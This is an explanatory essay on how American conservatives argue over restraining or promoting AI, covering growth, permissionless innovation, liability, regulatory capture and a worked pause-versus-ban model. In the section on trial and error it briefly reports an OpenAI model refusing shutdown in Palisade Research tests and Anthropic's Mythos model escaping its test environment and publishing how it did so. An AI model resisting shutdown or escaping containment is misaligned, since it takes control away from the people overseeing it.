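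Not all oil states neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how much rulers fear revolt. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this variation by listing Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's record suggests that a ruler with an independent income may leave people comfortable but dependent on his decisions. This is closer to what Conti fears, since he objects even to a lavish system of dependence.

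Researchers also dispute whether oil hinders democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no general resource curse. They argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often, and five times as often when only larger producers were counted as oil states. They attribute the change to who received the profits. A few international companies kept most of them until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms on the companies.

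This history complicates Conti's argument. The comparison with oil fits a government that collects the profits from AI. If the companies kept most of the money, the government would lack that income, and the greater danger would be Conti's other fear, that AI companies will replace the state and rule directly. Yet he welcomes plans to partly nationalize the companies as a sign that people are recognizing the threat, even though those plans would make the United States more like an oil state.

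The oil evidence also has little bearing on established democracies. Andersen and Ross studied whether autocracies became democratic, not whether democracies failed. Their group of long-standing oil producers includes the United States and Canada. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly high levels of democracy did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an efficient civil service before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

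Americans would keep their votes even if they lost their jobs, so Conti needs to explain why politicians would stop answering to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers a possible explanation, which is that citizens' power may depend less on elections than on the state's need for their cooperation. People whose work nobody needs cannot strike, and a president who wanted to ignore an election would not have to worry about robot soldiers refusing orders. This is plausible, but no country has yet tested it.

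If the theory is right, a country should build strong institutions before it automates. *Position* recommends passing a token tax, a tax on the use of AI, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Such a tax could pay for a sovereign wealth fund like Norway's. The tax would also make the government more dependent on revenue from AI, so the law would have to make it hard for whoever holds office to draw on the money.

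### Thinking for oneself

Conti, who teaches political philosophy, is troubled that some students now ask chatbots questions such as whether equality matters more than liberty. He thinks such questions have more than one plausible answer, and that people have to settle them by finding out what convinces them. He calls handing them to a machine "moral surrender." He also worries that people who can get a confident answer to anything will stop noticing how little they know. He sees a similar drawback even in a useful tool such as machine translation, because a student who can translate any text at once will never have to learn a language for the sake of efficiency.

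Conti thinks chatbots also make people more alike. A language model bases its answers on statistical patterns in human writing, and he infers that it returns average opinions in average prose. It can also make stories and songs to suit each person's tastes, which would leave people with less culture in common. He therefore expects Americans to become more uniform and more isolated.

The nineteenth-century French writer Alexis de Tocqueville had a similar fear about democracy. He thought people who loved comfort and cared mainly about their own affairs might let a mild bureaucracy run their lives, until they lost the inclination to think for themselves. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a benevolent despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything for a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings could develop under him. Mill ended *On Liberty* by warning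 that a state that stunts its people can achieve nothing great with them. Conti tells his readers to replace "state" with "technology" in that warning.

The replacement changes Mill's argument, because a despot's subjects must obey him, while a person can ignore a chatbot or argue with it. *On Liberty* also holds that society may restrict adults only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. Mill might well have deplored people who let a machine think for them, but on this principle he would have tried to persuade them rather than take the machine away. He made an exception for children, so his work better supports limits on what chatbots may do with minors. Conti replies that although the state cannot give people's lives meaning, it can prevent conditions that make a meaningful life much harder. Many conservatives would accept that, but it goes further than Mill did.

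Conti also oversimplifies how models work. A model's answer depends on what the user asks, so someone who requests the best case for monarchy will not get the average view of monarchy. Most people do not ask for unusual views, though, and if millions accept similar default answers, their writing may still converge.

Models can also learn behavior from one another's published output. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations that users posted became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behavior in another company's model. The harm was small, but nobody had planned for the character to spread. Conti mostly offers his experience as a teacher as evidence that chatbots weaken people's thinking, which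 is a question for experiments.

### Tools that people cannot refuse

People can keep thinking for themselves only if they can get by without AI, and Conti doubts that they will be able to. He recalls that around 2011 about two in three Americans with a mobile phone did not have a smartphone. Less than ten years later, many jobs and schools effectively required one, partly because employers and universities asked people to confirm their identity on a phone before logging in. Congress never ordered anyone to buy a smartphone, but someone who valued being unreachable now had to choose between that and making a living. Conti suspects that the vast majority of people wish nobody had invented the smartphone, but he cites no survey.

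He explains this with "network power," a term from the legal scholar David Singh Grewal. Grewal (2008), in *Network Power*, a talk about his book on globalization, explained that a shared standard, such as a language or a file format, becomes more valuable as more people use it, and that this growing advantage can gradually eliminate the alternatives. People around the world learn English because other people speak it, not because it is a better language, and each new speaker gives others another reason to learn it. Nobody forces them, but their choices together reduce the options of people who would have preferred something else. A review of the book in Ethics & International Affairs, *Network Power* (2009), describes this as taking part by choice but not necessarily voluntarily.

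Grewal also thinks a standard can pass a "threshold of inevitability," after which it no longer needs the power that first spread it. He says English would remain the world's language even if the United States vanished. If AI passed a similar point, people would still have to use it if its developers went bankrupt.

Smartphones fit this theory better than chatbots do. A chatbot can help a person whose friends have never tried one, whereas a language is useless to its only speaker. Much of the pressure to use AI comes from ordinary competition. If one law firm uses AI to draft contracts in an hour, its rivals must work faster or charge less. But network effects could grow stronger. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that as AI enters more conversation and entertainment, people who avoid it will miss out on social life, and that some activities may become impossible without it, much as people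 now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

Conti expects something similar to happen to driving. Self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, so insurers may raise their prices until few people can afford to drive themselves, even if it stays legal. This example also shows the weakness of the argument. Insurance would cost more because human drivers injure more people, and those people have an interest in the matter too. Electricity and the car also made older ways of living harder, but few conservatives think governments should have suppressed them. A ban on AI would also take a choice away from everyone who wants to use it.

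Conti answers that the most likely outcomes are AI that everyone effectively has to use or AI that nobody uses. Grewal's own remedies fall between these. He believes that resisting network power takes organized politics, because people deciding one at a time cannot stop a change they might have rejected together. For example, Hebrew became a spoken language again because a community committed itself to reviving it. He would use regulation against a dominant company such as Microsoft, and public money for language teaching so that poor people could learn a global language without losing their own. In *Globalization and Cultural Convergence*, an extract from his book, he also argues that people cannot simply reject globalization, because it has already transformed them. His argument therefore supports Conti's claims that individual choice is not enough and that acting early is easier than acting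 late, but it does not support suppression. A law could instead require banks, schools and public offices to serve people who do not use AI.

### Family and human dignity

A group of social conservatives had already proposed something like this for smartphones. First Things' *A Future for the Family*, a statement by Littlejohn and four other writers and policy experts, calls for people to be able to take part fully in the economy and society without a smartphone, so that owning one remains "a true consumer choice." The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right*, a press release from January 29, 2025, presented the statement as a way to protect children from technology and to use technology to renew home life. Catholic World Report's *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing* (2025) reported 28 signatories, including Governor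 Cox and Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank.

The authors warn that new technology threatens to make the family "functionally and biologically unnecessary." They blame a market that developed technology for armies, bureaucracies and corporations without considering families. Only some of their ten principles concern AI. In one, they oppose the commodification of sex, including AI sexual companions, sex robots, violent pornography and deepfakes. In another, they favor technology that makes workers more skilled over technology that replaces them. They would balance the pace of automation with investment in new jobs and training, to protect wages that can support a family.

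The statement says that conservatives "must welcome dynamic innovation" but should oppose the deployment of technologies that undermine human goods. That could justify keeping particular products off the market, but the statement does not call for suppressing AI. It also favors open-source software, which anyone can copy and change, because it makes families and towns less dependent on distant companies. If people applied this principle to AI, models would end up on many private computers, where a ban would be hardest to enforce. *Stop Hacking Humans*, a companion essay in The New Atlantis, similarly calls for leaders to direct technology toward healing people and away from "hacking" them.

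Technology could also help families. In February 2025, Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed an alliance between the technology industry and the pro-family movement. She argued that technology could make working from home easier and education cheaper. The First Things article also supports flexible work. John Ehrett, writing in The New Atlantis, thinks the alliance was bound to fail because the two sides disagreed about what a human person is. This disagreement may explain why they distrust each other, but it does not show that any particular product harms families. A parent who homeschools may want an AI tutor for her children and still want to outlaw AI companions for teenagers. Concern for the family is therefore a better argument for limiting particular products than for suppressing AI in general.

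Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, comes to a similar conclusion in the Washington Examiner's *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026). He rejects efficiency as the highest good and wants AI to assist workers, not replace them. He asks that the apps children use most verify ages and be more open about how they operate. But he also lists coding, along with bomb disposal and nuclear cleanup, as dangerous or dehumanizing work that machines should take over. Many programmers would disagree, and a policy of protecting meaningful work would have to settle such disputes.

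Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. The Vatican's notice of its May 25 release, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence." Leo signed it on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labor. Leo XIII accepted industry and defended private property against socialism, but he also said that employers owed workers enough to live on and that the law should help more people become owners. A call to safeguard people can support firm limits on a technology, but it is not in itself a call to suppress the technology.

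Christian conservatives also have a reason to reject part of Conti's argument. He says even a generous basic income would be inconsistent with human dignity, because human beings exist to produce and achieve. In Christian teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image, and a newborn or a dying patient has as much of it as an engineer. If so, a machine that outperforms everyone cannot take away their dignity, although governments and employers might treat people as if they had lost it.

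Conti makes a better argument about dignity when he writes about words. He asks readers to imagine finding letters from their late grandmother, then learning that she had access to a chatbot when she wrote them. They could no longer be sure that the words were hers, so the letters would tell them less about her. This loss could occur without mass unemployment or any failure to control AI, but it would be smaller if people routinely told each other when they had used AI.

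## The innovation-first case on the right

Conti's essay drew a reply in August 2026 from James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that he "couldn't disagree more" with the idea that conservatives should oppose advances in AI. *FP! Week In Review #45*, an issue of his newsletter Faster, Please!, summarizes his reasons. He argues that people still prize art made by human beings, and that schools can solve the problems AI causes them while gaining a good tutor. Human effort has kept its value through 250 years of technological progress, he says, and economists who consider scenarios of very rapid AI progress still expect plenty of work for people decades from now. He also thinks that Conti, like many technologists, underestimates the practical obstacles to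 a sudden transformation of the world.

Most of these points are predictions about AI and don't settle what the government should permit. To answer that question, innovation-first conservatives appeal to economic growth, the limits of what officials can know, the dangers of state power and the American tradition of invention.

### Growth and the lives nobody counts

The growth argument begins with things nearly all conservatives want, all of which depend on a productive economy. Families need good wages, the armed forces need expensive equipment, and the government needs revenue to pay for pensions and interest on its debt. New technology is the main source of higher productivity, so if AI could raise productivity a great deal, a government that holds it back makes the country poorer and weaker.

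Small differences in growth matter because they compound. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year will be about 1.8 times its present size in 30 years. At 3 percent it will be about 2.4 times as large as it is now, or a third larger than at the slower rate. With the same tax rates, the government would collect roughly a third more revenue.

Pethokoukis believes Americans have already lost decades of faster growth. In his 2023 book *The Conservative Futurist*, he asks why the future people expected in the 1960s never arrived, and puts much of the blame on regulation and a culture that became afraid of progress. *Accelerating to Where?*, a critical review in The New Atlantis, quotes his list of missing inventions, which includes clean fusion power, flying taxis and a universal antivirus vaccine.

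Supporters also measure lost progress in lives. Newspapers report the deaths when a regulator approves a drug that kills patients, but when a regulator delays a drug that would have saved patients, their families usually never find out. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research center at Stanford University, argues that the precautionary principle leaves out these losses because it counts the risks a technology adds but not the hazards it removes. It gives blood transfusions, MRI scans and air bags as examples. The essay also cites research showing that people overestimate risks that are unfamiliar or hard to understand, which describes AI's risks well. In September 2026, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026) reversed the usual worry that AI will be too powerful.

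Conservatives who favor restraint doubt that growth will reach the people it is supposed to help. The family statement published by First Things supports a dynamic economy but says the market "has failed to produce a technological order that uplifts the family." Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, called the statement radical in the title of a February 2025 article. The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say* made a similar complaint about Katherine Boyle's proposed alliance between technology companies and families. Boyle had praised Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, and the "influencer economy" for helping women earn money at home. The article replied that these fall far short of what families need, and that the industry also sells genetic screening that leads parents to discard embryos, a moral disagreement that economic growth would not settle.

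Growth also helps most families through their wages, so the argument depends on whether people keep their jobs. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free," according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. If he is right, the growth argument is strong. But if AI comes to do nearly all human work, as Conti expects, national income could rise while most families lost their wages. Innovation-first conservatives have said less about how the government would then distribute the gains, probably because the obvious methods involve the large welfare state they oppose.

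The argument about uncounted lives is sound, but it also applies to people who might die in an AI catastrophe, who are just as invisible today as patients who might die without an AI-designed drug. The Hoover examples also differ from superintelligence because a bad blood transfusion harms one patient, and doctors can learn from the mistake before treating the next. And limiting one kind of AI need not mean losing all the benefits of the others. Miller would shut down all work on superintelligence but still allow specialized systems, including those that might find new medicines.

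Pethokoukis's point about practical obstacles also weakens the growth argument. If hospitals and factories take ten years to absorb existing models, people will have more time to adapt, as he expects, but a pause on larger models would also delay fewer cures and less growth than supporters of the growth argument fear.

### Trial and error against prior approval

Another argument concerns what officials can know. It has four premises:

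1. Nobody can foresee all the uses and harms of a new technology.
2. People find them out by trying it, so the knowledge ends up scattered among many users and companies.
3. An official who must approve a product before its release has to decide without that knowledge.
4. When harms do appear, people can usually adapt to them or correct them.

The conclusion is that governments should let people try new things and deal with problems as they arise.

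Much of the reasoning behind the innovation-first case comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society." He argued that no central planner could gather the facts needed to run an economy, because they are scattered among people who each know only a little about particular circumstances. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a source of tin disappears, for example, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, though few of them know why.

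In *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, Hayek praised conservatives for seeing that language, law and morals had grown without anyone designing them. But he thought they admired such growth only in the past and lacked the courage to welcome it in the present. A liberal, in his older European sense of someone who wants to limit government, would "let change run its course even if we cannot predict where it will lead." Hayek also complained that conservatives offered no direction of their own, so they could only slow a society down while other people dragged them along.

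Adam Thierer, who now works at the free-market R Street Institute, turned this outlook into a rule for policy. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that people who want to restrict an invention should have to justify the restriction. He thinks a government that plans for every worst case will prevent the best outcomes. He gives the example of 23andMe, which sold a $99 home genetic test. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration ordered it to stop marketing the health information in the kit, and when the product returned, customers could see only some of their results. Thierer would rather rely on education, social pressure and existing law than on a new permit system. He accepts that some rules are necessary, but wants officials to weigh the costs and benefits of each one first.

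Writers on the right have applied the same reasoning to AI. Bolt (2026), in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, argues that lawmakers are relying on predictions when practical effects should guide policy. In 2023, when hundreds of technologists called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, responded with a list of failed predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The article also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who saw no point in designing controls before anyone knew how future AI might fail.

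The failed prophecies are a good reason to distrust confident dates and percentages, but weaker evidence that the dangers were imaginary. Humanity's survival of the Cold War does not show that the risk of nuclear war was small, and no one would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction. Governments also spent decades trying to reduce the danger Russell warned about.

Hanson's advice to wait is harder to follow now that some failures have appeared. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute lists several in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). In experiments by Palisade Research, an OpenAI model refused to shut down when told to. Anthropic's Mythos model escaped its restricted test environment, then posted details of how it had done so on public websites without being asked. These incidents do not prove that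 a catastrophe is coming, but they give people who wanted to learn from experience before regulating something to learn from. *Reason* had also reassured its readers that GPT-4 could reason only when someone prompted it, but this is less reassuring now that models carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Hayek wrote that if conservatives merely disliked overly rapid change in institutions and public policy, "the case for caution and slow process is indeed strong." Sunstein, in *On Being A Conservative*, adds that Hayek tended to favor gradual change and greatly admired Burke. But Hayek objected to conservatives who used the government to hold change to a pace that suited them, so he would probably have opposed a ban on chatbots.

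A follower of Hayek might worry about AI for a different reason. Hayek valued an economy in which millions of people make decisions from their own knowledge. If most people and companies took their advice from three or four models, a few developers could influence decisions across the whole economy, much as a central planner would. Unlike people under a central planner, users could switch to another model, but this would matter less if the models gave similar advice.

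### When nobody can undo the error

Trial and error works if people notice a mistake, survive it and can correct it. Thierer recognizes this limit. He notes that governments already restrict uranium and bazookas, and he would allow at least a light form of precaution where an invention threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. In a table of cases he adds that the harm should be highly probable. He would generally reject precaution for harms that are unlikely, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial.

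Conti wants to suppress both superintelligence and chatbots that imitate people, and Thierer's tests give different answers for each.

| Thierer's test | People lose control of superintelligence | Chatbots weaken thinking and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Disputed; Miller puts extinction well over 50 percent | Disputed |
| Tangible | Yes | Mostly no |
| Immediate | Disputed | Yes, if Conti is right |
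| Irreversible | Yes | Partly |
| Catastrophic | Yes | No, unless the effects are extreme |

Thierer's rule therefore gives little support to a ban on chatbots for adults. Conti would reply that the rule excludes his main concern because it treats harm to the mind as less important than harm to the body. But parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death are describing a tangible and irreversible harm, so they have a better case for precaution even on Thierer's terms.

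For superintelligence, the answer depends on how strictly one applies the tests for probability and timing. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing, even though a crash would not be "highly probable." The larger the possible loss, the smaller the chance needed to justify precaution. Requiring immediate harm causes a similar problem, because if developers can control a system only before they finish building it, a government that waits until the danger is immediate will act too late.

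Thierer makes another exception that could matter more to conservatives. He says prudence is easier to justify for human cloning and genetic engineering because they concern "the future of what it means to be human." He did not think most technologies raised such questions, and in 2016 he mocked stories of killer robots inspired by the *Terminator* films. But Conti makes almost the same claim about AI that Thierer makes about cloning and genetic engineering. Anyone who agreed with Conti about AI's effects on thought and family life could use Thierer's exception to argue for restraint.

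Developers answer that gradual release preserves trial and error. In an essay quoted in *Reason*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that companies should release less powerful versions first, so that nobody has only "one shot to get it right." This is sensible for many faults, because users of a weak model will find problems that its designers missed, but it works less well for faults that appear only in stronger models. A model that cannot break into a bank's computers gives its developer little evidence about how one with that ability would behave. Gradual release also requires someone to stop if a test goes badly, but a company whose rivals are close behind has a strong reason to continue.

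Some conservatives would let companies proceed with AI development but make them pay for the damage. Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can show that it was careless. The title refers to the Babylonian king whose code punished a builder if a house collapsed. Strict liability suits people who distrust regulators, since courts act only after an injury and no official has to predict harm. It also gives developers a reason to take care.

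However, liability cannot cover the worst cases. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a trillion-dollar penalty would deter it no more than one that bankrupted it. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court to hear the claim. A government could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers would then decide who could build AI, much as a licensing agency would.

### Who gains from the rules

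The limited-government argument has two main claims. One is that regulation protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and help write the rules. The other is that officials who control AI will also control speech and private computing. Those who accept both conclude that the proposed remedies are more dangerous than most of the harms they are meant to prevent.

Jon Decker, head of the advocacy group American Commitment, makes the first claim in *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He says young industries often oppose regulation, then change their minds once they are large enough to use it against competitors. He accuses Anthropic of doing this by endorsing new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. He also quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who said the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy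 based on fearmongering." Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Vance raised the same suspicion in Paris, warning that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead.

This is a reasonable objection to licensing, but a weaker one to other measures. Lawmakers can exempt small companies by applying a rule only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power. Whether a rule is good also does not depend on whether companies have selfish reasons to support or oppose it. A complete ban would not protect the leading companies, because it would outlaw the product they sell. A ban only on larger models could protect them, however, because no one would be allowed to overtake them.

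Thayer replies that AI is already concentrated, with a few companies controlling the most advanced models, the largest sets of training data and the computers needed to compete. He compares this with social media, where he thinks governments waited too long and let a few firms become entrenched. Thierer draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He told Congress that personal computers and the internet had flourished because they were "largely born free," and asked for a temporary moratorium on excessive state regulation of AI so that it could develop the same way. They disagree partly because Thierer counts the products and companies that light regulation made possible, while Thayer counts the market power and the harm to children that followed. Both sets of results are real, so the history of the internet does not settle the dispute.

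The investor Marc Andreessen made the claim about speech in a June 2023 essay. According to Fortune (2023), he admitted that any platform must forbid some things, such as incitement to violence, but argued that even attempts to restrict "egregiously terrible" content would lead outsiders to demand more and more censorship. Decker expects federal standards for AI to impose a left-wing outlook, whereas in a free market people can avoid a biased model and choose another. *Dear Conservatives*, published in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, adds that if conservatives ignore AI, people who do not share their worldview will go on training the models. This is a good argument against a boycott but a weaker one against a ban, which would stop everyone.

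The Trump administration has had trouble keeping politics out of AI. Vance promised in Paris that American AI would be free from ideological bias and that the government would never restrict citizens' free speech (Madhani and Adamson, 2025, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*). In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell other models to the public, but officials must decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants government contracts has a reason to please them.

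Thayer worries more about private power. A company with a large market share and its own political opinions could influence what millions of people believe, and a foreign government could press the company to censor. Switching models is an adequate remedy if several good ones exist and people can detect the bias, but neither condition is certain.

Thierer also argues that stopping frontier AI would require control over computing itself. In *Articles by Adam Thierer*, on the website that collects his work, he warns against creating "a very real existential risk," meaning authoritarian control of computation and science, to prevent a hypothetical one. The warning applies better to a thorough ban on private AI than to a limit on the largest training runs, which few companies can afford. Comparing that limit with authoritarian rule overstates its effects, although a government could later expand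 the powers it gained.

Not everyone who prefers light regulation wants a small government. An essay from the Ronald Reagan Institute recommends a presumption against regulation, but also massive spending on defense and research, controls on technology exports, and more human space exploration. Writing for the same institute, Jaffer asks conservatives to try incentives before penalties. Subsidies and military contracts can also favor well-connected companies, so innovation-first conservatives who fear capture should watch this spending as closely as they watch regulators.

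### Invention as an American tradition

Conti draws mainly on British writers to explain what conservatives should conserve. His opponents answer that Americans inherited something different. They say that free enterprise and invention are part of the American way of life, and that the country became rich and strong by using new machines. They conclude that conservatives who want to preserve this inheritance should support AI.

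Hayek gives this argument its best historical support. He wrote that what Europeans called liberalism was "the common tradition on which the American polity had been built," so defending the American tradition meant defending liberty. He thought European conservatism was alien to the United States. Yet he valued American institutions more for matching his ideals than for being old or American, which is why he refused to call himself a conservative.

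Pethokoukis offers Ronald Reagan as his model. Reagan liked to quote Thomas Paine's line, "We have it within our power to begin the world over again." He proposed to end the threat of nuclear attack with a new technology, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and in 1988 he told students in Moscow that humanity was breaking through "the material conditions of existence." But Paine was Burke's great opponent in the debate over the French Revolution, and for Conti his line would be a very clear example of the wish to remake society. Pethokoukis partly admits the difficulty when he suggests that Reagan may have been "a genetic error in the DNA of American conservatism." Reagan's popularity shows that many conservatives will vote for an optimist about technology, but not that his optimism was conservative.

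Vance's speech in Paris gave the argument official backing. He compared AI to the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) and said that countries would win the future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He credited American success to "an open regulatory environment" that had encouraged companies to experiment and invest (VOA). He expected the United States to receive more than half of the $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028. In R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, Thierer welcomed the speech as a rejection of precaution and an endorsement of permissionless innovation.

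Vance's speech at the AI summit also addressed workers and safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists Vance's four priorities as American leadership, light regulation, freedom from bias, and a growth path that favors workers. Hodges's approving article, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), quotes his assurance that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window."

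The administration's AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025, with three executive orders, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* criticizes as badly out of step with the danger. The plan predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and argues that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy this early. It tells agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award some federal funds. It also calls for the government to speed up permits for data centers, help companies export American AI, fund research into how models work and test frontier models for national security threats, so the administration did not simply leave AI to the market. The plan's main justification is that America must win a race with rival powers, an argument that depends on what China does.

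Hayek would have disliked the White House's appeal to national dominance. He warned that thinking of an industry as "ours" is only a short step from demanding that it serve the national interest, and he considered nationalism a bridge from conservatism to collectivism. Conservatives who cite him in support of free experiment will therefore find it hard to combine his argument with the White House's.

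Restraint-minded conservatives also dispute the history. Joe Lonsdale, in his Dallas debate with Joe Allen, had appealed to the railroads and the Boeing 747. But Congress created a commission to regulate railroads in 1887, and federal officials had to certify the 747 before it could carry passengers, so the American tradition includes prior approval as well as invention. Allen himself answered with an argument about consent, which draws on a tradition of self-government at least as old in America as the railroad. Smith reports him saying that ordinary people "are subject to the decisions made by billionaires, and we were not consulted."

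Yingling finds a compromise in Benjamin Disraeli, the Victorian Conservative leader. Disraeli said in 1867 that change was constant and that the important question was whether it respected "the manners, the customs, the laws, and the traditions of a people." By that standard, a conservative could support the use of AI in laboratories while opposing its use in nurseries.

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," published in October 2023, takes a more radical position than any of these. It calls for deliberately accelerating technology and says slowing AI will cause deaths, which it describes as a form of murder. It lists the precautionary principle, tech ethics and even risk management among the ideas it calls enemies. Thierer, by contrast, accepts precaution for catastrophic threats and wants officials to weigh costs and benefits.

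Andreessen also says little in the manifesto about preserving anything. He paraphrases the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who in 1909 called for the destruction of museums and libraries, and he writes that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one. Conservatives may share his hopes for growth, but his manifesto is a poor guide to the innovation-first case, and refuting it would not refute the arguments of Hayek and Thierer.

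### Is trusting the market conservative?

In May 2026, the Washington Examiner invited conservative think tanks to debate the role of the state in the economy. The opening essay in the series, *The right way forward* (2026), describes a dispute from the 1950s. Followers of Hayek thought tradition threatened freedom, and followers of Russell Kirk thought libertarians had no roots or morals. Their dispute produced "fusionism," the theory that freedom and virtue support each other. Limited government would be the means and a virtuous life the end. Fusionism became the basis of Reagan's coalition.

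Most contributors wrote about tariffs, housing and labor, but their general positions also apply to AI. The Washington Examiner quotes David Burton of Advancing American Freedom, who treats industrial policy and "common good conservatism" as left-wing ideas under new names. Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute says politicians use the language of populism to justify handouts to business.

Thayer took the other side on AI. He argued that conservatives have always passed laws to protect the family, wages and national security, and that markets need antitrust and consumer protection laws. He cited a statistic that 42 percent of children use AI chatbots for companionship, and noted that Amodei himself warns of catastrophe. Yet he asked only for clear rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, and rejected "heavy-handed regulation." A week later, in the same section of the paper,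 Decker defended a "decentralized, hands-off approach" as the American way.

Thayer and Decker disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Neither wants to suppress AI, and Decker mainly objects to a set of rules that he believes one company wrote for itself. Thayer overstates his opponents' position when he calls it "do nothing," since Thierer and Carroll would both let courts punish companies that cause harm. Thayer and Decker differ mainly over timing. Thayer wants rules before the market settles, while Decker thinks early rules would settle it in favor of the largest companies.

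AI puts more strain on fusionism than tariffs do. The theory assumes that people left free will keep the habits that make them virtuous. Conti claims that people who freely choose chatbots will lose those habits. If he is right, conservatives must sometimes choose between freedom, the means, and virtue, the end. The same tension has appeared at the American Enterprise Institute, Pethokoukis's own think tank. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, the institute gathered a group of mostly social conservatives to consider what AI means for human purpose, and their statement avoided regulation altogether.

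Peter Laffin, who edits the series, had hoped that open argument would produce a new synthesis, but by October he was gloomier about AI. Laffin (2026) argues in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to* that regulation requires a shared morality that Americans no longer have, and that the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small. He and Conti both doubt that the government can regulate AI well, but Conti concludes that the government should stop AI, while Laffin concludes that development should go ahead. Laffin's position also lacks the confidence in human adaptation that supports Hayek's and Thierer's case, since someone who expects catastrophes and can only hope they will be small has no particular reason to believe that trial and error will work.

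## Formal models of when to slow a dangerous technology

Conservatives who want to hold AI back and those who trust trial and error disagree partly about how likely a disaster is, what people would lose by waiting, and whether they would learn anything by waiting. Economists and philosophers have built models that make these quantities explicit. The models cannot supply the true numbers for AI, but they show which numbers matter and which policies a given argument supports.

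### A worked example

Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years and then become obsolete. There is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it causes a single irreversible loss of 300. A government wants the best result on average and has four choices. In the table, p is the probability that the technology is dangerous.

| Choice | Value at 5 percent risk | Value at any risk p |
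|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 − 15 = 5 | 20 − 300p |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year and learn for certain | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 10 × (1 − p) |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 10 − 300p, or 0 if that is negative |

If a government waits and learns nothing, the danger is the same but only one year of benefits is left. Deploying late would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the government would do better not to deploy at all.

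A ban beats deploying now when p is above about 6.7 percent (20 − 300p < 0). An informative pause beats deploying now when p is above about 3.4 percent (10 × (1 − p) > 20 − 300p). Between those figures, deploying now is better than a ban but worse than an informative pause. The pause also beats a ban whenever p is below 100 percent. People who want caution because they do not know what a technology will do therefore have a better argument for a pause than for a ban, provided they would learn something from the pause.

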